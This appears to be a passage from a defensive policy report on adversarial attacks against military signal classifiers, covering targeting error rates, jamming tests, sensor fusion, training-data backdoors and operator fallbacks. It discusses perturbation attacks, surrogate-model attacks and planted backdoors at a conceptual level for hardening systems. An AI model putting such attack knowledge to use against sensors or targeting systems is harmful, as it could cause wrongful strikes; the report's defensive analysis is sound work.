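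### Cueing a weapon

A label that helps select a target needs much stronger support, because a false positive can kill the wrong people. Modulation is weak evidence of identity in any case, since civilian and friendly radios may use the same types as enemy ones.

Suppose one in 100 transmitters in an area belongs to an enemy unit that a commander wants to strike. The classifier flags 95% of that unit's signals and 2% of everyone else's. A flagged signal has only a 32% chance of coming from the unit, because the other 99 transmitters produce most of the flags. If a second, independent source, perhaps a drone camera, confirms 90% of real targets and wrongly confirms 5% of others, a signal that passes both tests has a 90% chance of coming from the unit.

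If the enemy learns to trigger the flag on any transmitter it likes, the label no longer distinguishes anything, and the camera's confirmation alone gives a 15% chance. Enemy decoys that also fool the camera, which this calculation leaves out, would lower that chance further. The commander may still see "90%" on the screen, because the software cannot detect that its error rates have changed.

Operators have less and less time to question a classifier's output. In a CBS News (2026) report from African Lion, an American-led exercise in Morocco, an officer said that a targeting decision that might have taken two or three hours five years earlier took three minutes with an AI platform. A person approved the target before the artillery received its order. That approval protects against a wrong label only if the person sees evidence other than the label and has time to consider it. Kunertova warns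 that decision-makers under time pressure may rely more on outputs that an enemy has compromised.

As the Zhurihe exercise illustrates, a battery that fires at a false target wastes ammunition and reveals its position to the enemy. For targeting, a modulation label should at most prompt someone to point another sensor at the transmitter.

### Testing against ordinary jamming

RAND's table of voice results is a reason to test classifiers against crude interference before sophisticated interference. If plain static or a small change in sampling rate already defeats a classifier, hardening it against computed perturbations does not address the easier attack.

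A useful trial would test the real receiver on the same signals with noise, pulsed noise, structured jamming and perturbations, each at the same PSR, and would also vary the symbol rate and centre frequency. Some of the perturbations should be computed on a surrogate model, since attacks computed on the target itself overstate what most enemies can do. Buyers need such a trial because published studies rarely compare perturbations with anything other than Gaussian noise. RAND recommended that the Pentagon reproduce published attacks in simulation or physically, partly because some of them do not work as described.

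### Keeping a conventional detector

Keeping an older, feature-based classifier alongside the network seems inexpensive, but the evidence is mixed on whether such classifiers resist perturbations. Zhang and colleagues suggested combining neural networks with hand-designed features for images, but also cited work in which hand-designed features proved vulnerable.

The larger difficulty is false alarms. Suppose the network labels 90% of ordinary bursts correctly and the older program 75%, with independent errors. Exactly one will be right on 30% of bursts, so a post that logs 1,000 a day would have at least 300 disagreements, more than analysts can examine. They could look only at disagreements on strong signals, where both programs should do well, or only at those from a sector of interest.

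Simpler conventional equipment, such as an energy detector and a direction finder, helps more. It records that somebody transmitted, when, on which frequency and from where, and a perturbation aimed at the modulation label does not change those records. The post should log this information before the classifier runs and never delete it because of a label.

### Sensors that do not fail together

RAND's researchers argued that an attack on one kind of sensor will usually not fool another. For example, a printed pattern that fools a camera has no effect on a radar. Two classifiers that use the same IQ samples lack this protection because both receive the same perturbation.

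Even separate sensors can fail at the same time, and simple voting works badly when they do. If three independent sensors are each wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If two of them always fail together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, no better than one sensor alone.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a fatal accident. In March 2018, an Uber test car equipped with lidar, radar and a camera hit a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In the last 5.6 seconds before the impact, the software reclassified her at least six times. Each time, it treated her as a new object and discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's track when its label changes, and American accident investigators reported that the new version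 would have avoided the collision.

The same rule would help a listening post. If the software links bursts by frequency, bearing and timing before using their labels, a radio that fools the classifier on 90% of its bursts appears as one transmitter whose modulation seems to change unusually often. That might attract attention where a single mislabelled burst would not. The method is weaker against radios that hop between frequencies or legitimately change modulation, and against a perturbation that always produces the same wrong label.

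Combining sensors makes deception harder but not impossible. The PLA's decoys imitate radar, heat and visual signatures at once. In Homeland Security News Wire's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a summary of another RAND report, the researchers expect AI to improve sensor fusion and also to help armies run elaborate deceptions against it. Burdette (2026), which has the same title, therefore recommends that the American military look for ways to use AI for deception.

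### Protecting data and parameters

RAND advised the Pentagon to prioritize protecting model parameters and training data, but also to weigh the cost. RAND's own test, which varied how much the attacker knew, suggests that secrecy gives only modest protection. However, the experiments with surrogate radio classifiers suggest that it may protect a listening post more.

Protecting training data from tampering probably deserves more money than secrecy, because corrupted data can plant a backdoor like Salmi and Bogucka's. An owner can log where each recording came from, who labelled it and who has changed the file since, and can keep a separate set of trusted recordings for testing. Testing on that set will catch a general loss of accuracy, but it will not reveal a trigger that none of the recordings contain.

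Suppliers need the same discipline, because experts in Kunertova's study thought espionage in suppliers' laboratories was likely. If a contractor supplied a post's model, the staff there should know which pretrained network it was built on and what the contractor's other customers received.

### A fallback for operators

Operators need a fallback that doesn't use the classifier and a rule for when to switch to it. RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems* reports that an ordinary malfunction is hard to distinguish from a deliberate attack. The rule should therefore depend on how well the classifier is performing, and operators should not have to prove that an enemy is responsible before they switch.

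Analysts could label 100 bursts a day by hand without seeing the classifier's answers. If the classifier normally agrees with them 90% of the time, the daily figure would vary by about three points by chance, so a fall to 80% would stand out the same day. This check would catch a new enemy waveform, heavy jamming or a faulty update. It would miss an attack that perturbs only one burst in a thousand. To catch those bursts, the post would still depend on bearings and linked tracks, which may also miss them.

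The hand labelling also keeps analysts in practice. Kunertova's experts considered people the most vulnerable part of military AI, partly because they lose skills they hand over to machines. She recommends that NATO maintain secondary systems that its forces have practised using. The PLA's newspaper raised a similar concern in 2025, warning that commanders could become dependent on technology and calling for war games in which they practise spotting and overruling bad advice from a machine.
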